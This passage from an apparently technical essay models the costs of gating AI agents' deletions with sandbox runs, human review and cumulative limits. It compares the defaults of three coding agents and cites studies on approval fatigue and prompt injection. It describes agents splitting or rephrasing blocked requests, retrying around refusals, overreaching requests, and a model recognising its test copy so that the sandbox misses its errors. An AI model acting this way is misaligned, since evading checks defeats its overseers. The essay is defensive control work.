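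The last column uses the earlier threshold B/(B + L), so at p = 2%, the gate blocks the permanent deletion and allows the recoverable one when a sandbox run fails. This assumes that the failure had nothing to do with the call. If the sandbox never started, p is unchanged, but if the copy crashed halfway through the deletion, the gate should treat the crash as a flag.

### What three products do by default

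GitLab's agent platform, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex also set rules by type of action. None of their documented defaults includes testing a call on a copy first.

| | GitLab | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows without review | Tools that only read | Most reads, and edits inside the project folder | Work that stays inside its sandbox |
| Isolates | Nothing under these rules | Commands, if its separate sandbox is on | Local commands, which have no network access and can write only in the workspace |
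| Refers to another model | Nothing | Most other calls | Nothing, unless the user turns on automatic review |
| Refers to a person | Tools that write or delete | Calls for which the user has required a prompt, and further calls after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Calls that need the network or write outside the workspace, and app calls labelled destructive |
| If the check fails | The agent gets no tools | The call doesn't run | The call doesn't run |

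GitLab's rules, which are still in beta, treat a small edit and an irreversible deletion alike unless an administrator changes the rules. The default table in the documentation requires approval for writing and deleting, but according to the same page, a tool with no configured rule is always allowed. A company that relies on these defaults should try a harmless deletion first to see which statement is true.

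According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new interactive sessions of Claude Code start in auto mode, where the classifier described earlier decides whether actions can run. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live services and actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. A user can lift some of these blocks by naming the exact action and its target.

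OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox for Codex. Calls that reach outside the sandbox need approval, so Codex could delete a database without a prompt only if it could reach the database from inside. If it used an app tool instead, the prompt would depend on whether the tool's developer had labelled it destructive, and such labels are often wrong. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company also restricts network traffic when its own staff use Codex. The agent can reach expected destinations, can't reach unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

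When a check fails, all three products block the call. That suits the permanent deletion but is too strict for the recoverable one, where blocking a call forgoes an average of $127.

### Human approval as a limited resource

A high approval rate is weak evidence that people aren't paying attention. If 2% of calls are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, slightly more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox but refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

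Changes in behaviour during a session are better evidence. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Among real users, 62% have avoided the prompts by turning off the checks or choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users still reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans may need more changes than single commands do, but people may also look harder at rare, easily understood questions.

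*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Better prompts help, but not enough. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

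| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the request's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

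Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. The further gain from arranging it could be due to chance. A sandbox run can supply this evidence, such as "340 of these customers have open orders", which is much more useful to a reviewer than the name of a deletion function.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily save their attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the request. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. This group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every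 action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since participants may have liked the extra help.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a fixed budget and concludes that referring every risky action can be less safe than referring fewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, beyond which the company slows its agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends that when several agents share one person, their questions go into a single queue and the agents can withdraw any they have since resolved.

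### When to refer a flagged call

Referring a flagged call to a person is worth more than blocking it when

(1 − p′)aB > p′mL + t

Here p′ is the chance that a flagged call is wrong, a and m are the shares of right and wrong calls that the reviewer approves, and t is the cost of the review.

For the permanent deletion, p′ is 27%. Even if the review were free and the reviewer approved every correct deletion, m would have to be below 1.1% for referral to beat blocking. None of the groups in Hossain and colleagues' study came close to that. At the approval rates of their most successful group, each referral of the permanent deletion would lose about $3,100 on average. Referring the recoverable deletion would lose $99, so the company should block either deletion when a run flags it.

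By contrast, with the same approval rates and the same p′, referring a flagged payment to a known supplier would gain $27 before the cost of the review, because the company would probably get its money back after a mistake. The company should therefore save its reviewers for calls with a limited loss, and for questions they can answer by checking something the gate can't, for example by phoning a new supplier.

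### A day with 600 deletions

Suppose the office's agents propose 600 deletions a day, each with the same figures as the permanent deletion. On average, 12 are wrong. The sandbox flags about 40, including 29 false alarms, and the gate blocks them all. About 559 correct deletions go ahead, saving $111,700 of staff time, along with about 1.2 wrong ones, which cost $60,000. After paying $3,000 for the sandbox runs, the company gains about $48,700 a day.

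Few operators would accept this. If the mistakes are independent, at least one $50,000 loss occurs on 70% of days, and about 300 occur in a working year. The gain is small amounts of saved staff time, whereas each loss is a serious failure the company has to explain to its customers. The gain would also disappear if the detection rate were 82% instead of 90%.

Capping batch size limits the damage only if someone checks between batches. Otherwise, twenty batches of 600 records do the same damage as one deletion of 12,000. Customer complaints are not a reliable check. A batch with a twentieth of the customers should produce complaints at about a twentieth of the rate, so the average time to notice a mistake would rise from 10 days to 200, and a 30-day pause would reveal only 14% of mistakes. An employee therefore has to inspect the first batch. A wrong deletion costs $2,500 if the employee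 finds it and $50,000 otherwise, so if the inspection finds 80% of the remaining mistakes, the average cost is $12,000.

The office could instead hide the records for 30 days before deleting them for good. That makes every deletion recoverable, with an expected loss of $3,450.

| Rule for deletions that pass the sandbox | Daily cost of missed mistakes | Daily net gain | Days with at least one $50,000 loss |
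|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything at once | $60,000 | $48,700 | 70% |
| Inspect a first batch of 600 records | $14,400 | $94,300, before the cost of inspection | 21% |
| Hide the records for 30 days, then delete | $4,100 | $104,600 | 6% |

The inspection is worth up to $81 per deletion. The 30-day delay needs no inspection, but the company must store the data longer, and it can't use the delay if it has a legal duty to erase the records at once.

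### Harm that builds up over many calls

The 70% figure assumes that the mistakes are independent. If all 600 deletions use the same faulty filter, they will all be wrong, and the sandbox may well miss them all. In the extreme case, 600 wrong deletions go through on one day in 500. The average loss is still $60,000 a day, but the $30 million is lost all at once, so the earlier objection about ruin applies again.

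A cumulative limit reduces such losses. If the gate allowed only 20 deletions a day with any one filter until an employee had checked the results, a shared fault could cost at most $1 million before that check. On a normal day, however, the other 580 deletions would have to wait. The gate has to count deletions across all the company's agents, because copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistakes.

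Steps that are harmless individually can also add up to harm. A gate that reviews only deletions of more than 1,000 records would let an agent delete all 12,000 in 24 calls of 500. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that lists a whole set of records through many small, authorised queries. Different agents may also carry out the steps. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes an example in which one agent reads a phone number from a sensitive source and a later agent writes it into a calendar note.

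Counting calls won't catch every case. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the gate has to check where the file's contents came from. Their monitor, which records this, detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without its record of those steps.

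For one of two agents, letting the monitor block actions reduced the share of attacked runs with an unauthorised effect from 43% to 5%. That agent also completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. When the monitor had incomplete records and blocked whatever it couldn't trace, only 77% of harmless tasks finished.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) sets cumulative limits automatically. In its example, an agent keeps restarting a service. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. The system takes some limits, such as a maximum number of emails, from the user's request. It sets others, on total calls, calls that change something and the amount of text processed, at the 95th percentile of past runs of similar tasks. About one normal task in 20 will therefore exceed each of these limits.

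The researchers tested the limits in AgentDyn, a set of simulated tasks with prompt injections, by adding them in stages. With only per-call rules from the user's request, 22.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding limits on totals, also taken from the request, cut this to 9.1% without lowering the share of harmless tasks completed. A list of permitted tools reduced it to 5.9%, and limits from past runs reduced it to 1.4%. That last step lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.0% to 63.3%, although a difference of this size could be due to chance. In a second set of tasks, the limits from past runs stopped no further attacks.

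Those limits only make the agent reconsider. The system raises the limit by half after each warning, so after three warnings it is more than three times its original level. A company that wants to cap its losses needs a limit that only a person can raise.

Cumulative limits also matter when an agent splits or rephrases a request that the gate has blocked. The agent may do this without bad intent, just to finish its task. If the gate has an independent 10% chance of missing each wrong call, an agent that submits five versions of a wrong call has a 41% chance of getting at least one through. The gate can prevent some of this by comparing requests by their effects on the copy, so that two differently worded commands that delete the same records count as one request.

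OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes another defence. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround, and it stops the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A stricter limit would stop useful retries too. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review and 7 were refused. After four of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to do the job.

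### Keeping the estimates up to date

The limits in the policy table depend on the accuracy of the estimates used to set them, so the company has to keep checking what happened with each action. It should log the estimate of p, the result of any run, the gate's decision and what an employee or customer later discovered. Some products can supply part of this record. For example, Codex can export its approval decisions and tool call results, but this is off by default.

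Flagged calls are the easiest to audit because someone may already be looking at them. But if the company audits only those calls, every wrong deletion it knows about will be one that the sandbox flagged. The detection rate will then appear to be 100%, no matter how many wrong deletions the sandbox missed.

The company would also underestimate p if a new model recognised the copy. Normally it would find about 11 wrong deletions among the day's flags and put p at 1.8%. If the new model caused d to fall to 30%, the company would find fewer than 4 and put p at 0.6%. The agent would seem three times as reliable, while wrong deletions going through had risen from 1.2 to 8.4 a day and the company was losing about $311,000 a day on average.

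Comparisons between gates can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic compares the 2.4% rate of serious harm in flagged auto mode sessions with 6.3% in flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand. If its safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate for auto mode would be lower even if the two modes were equally safe.

Auditing a random sample of the deletions that passed corrects this bias. Suppose an employee audits every flagged deletion and a random 10% of the others, or about 56 a day. Each mistake in the sample represents ten. Over 20 days, the company would expect to find 216 wrong deletions among the flagged ones and 2.4 in the sample, which represent 24 misses. The correct detection rate is therefore 216/240, or 90%. If the company forgot to multiply by ten, it would get 99%.

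Such a small number of mistakes leaves the estimate uncertain. If 0.21% of the deletions that pass are wrong, the company would typically need to audit about 4,000 of them to show that the rate is below 0.40%. Planting known mistakes is much quicker. If the sandbox flags 72 of 80 planted wrong deletions, the company can be fairly confident that the sandbox catches more than 82% of mistakes of that kind. The random audit is still necessary because it can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends also planting errors among approval requests to measure how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload.

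The company should also audit a random sample of blocked calls, including those it blocked without a run. Otherwise, a gate that blocked everything would appear to make no mistakes. The sample shows how many correct calls the gate blocks, and the company needs it to estimate both f and p.

After any change of model, the company should estimate p, d and f again. Other warning signs should also trigger a stricter rule.

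| Trigger | Rule until the company has new estimates |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or the sandbox changes | Block permanent deletions and sandbox every recoverable one |
| The audits put p above 3.6% | Block permanent deletions |
| The sandbox flags fewer than 82% of planted mistakes | Block permanent deletions |
| More than 0.40% of audited deletions that passed are wrong | Block permanent deletions |
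| A five-day week has fewer than 170 or more than 230 flags | Hold the deletions that pass and audit more of them |
| Reviewers approve more than 40% of planted wrong payments to known suppliers | Block flagged payments instead of referring them |

The expected number of flags in a week is 201, and chance alone would put the actual number outside the range in about 3% of weeks. A fall in flags deserves as much attention as a rise, since it may mean that the sandbox has stopped detecting mistakes.

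Blocking all 600 deletions for a day forgoes $48,700, slightly less than the cost of one wrong deletion. The company can therefore tighten the rule on a suspicion, but it should relax it only on good evidence, which for a new model means the 83 or so clean cases calculated earlier. To collect that evidence during the block, the company has to keep running the proposed deletions on the copy and checking them, because customers won't report mistakes that were blocked.
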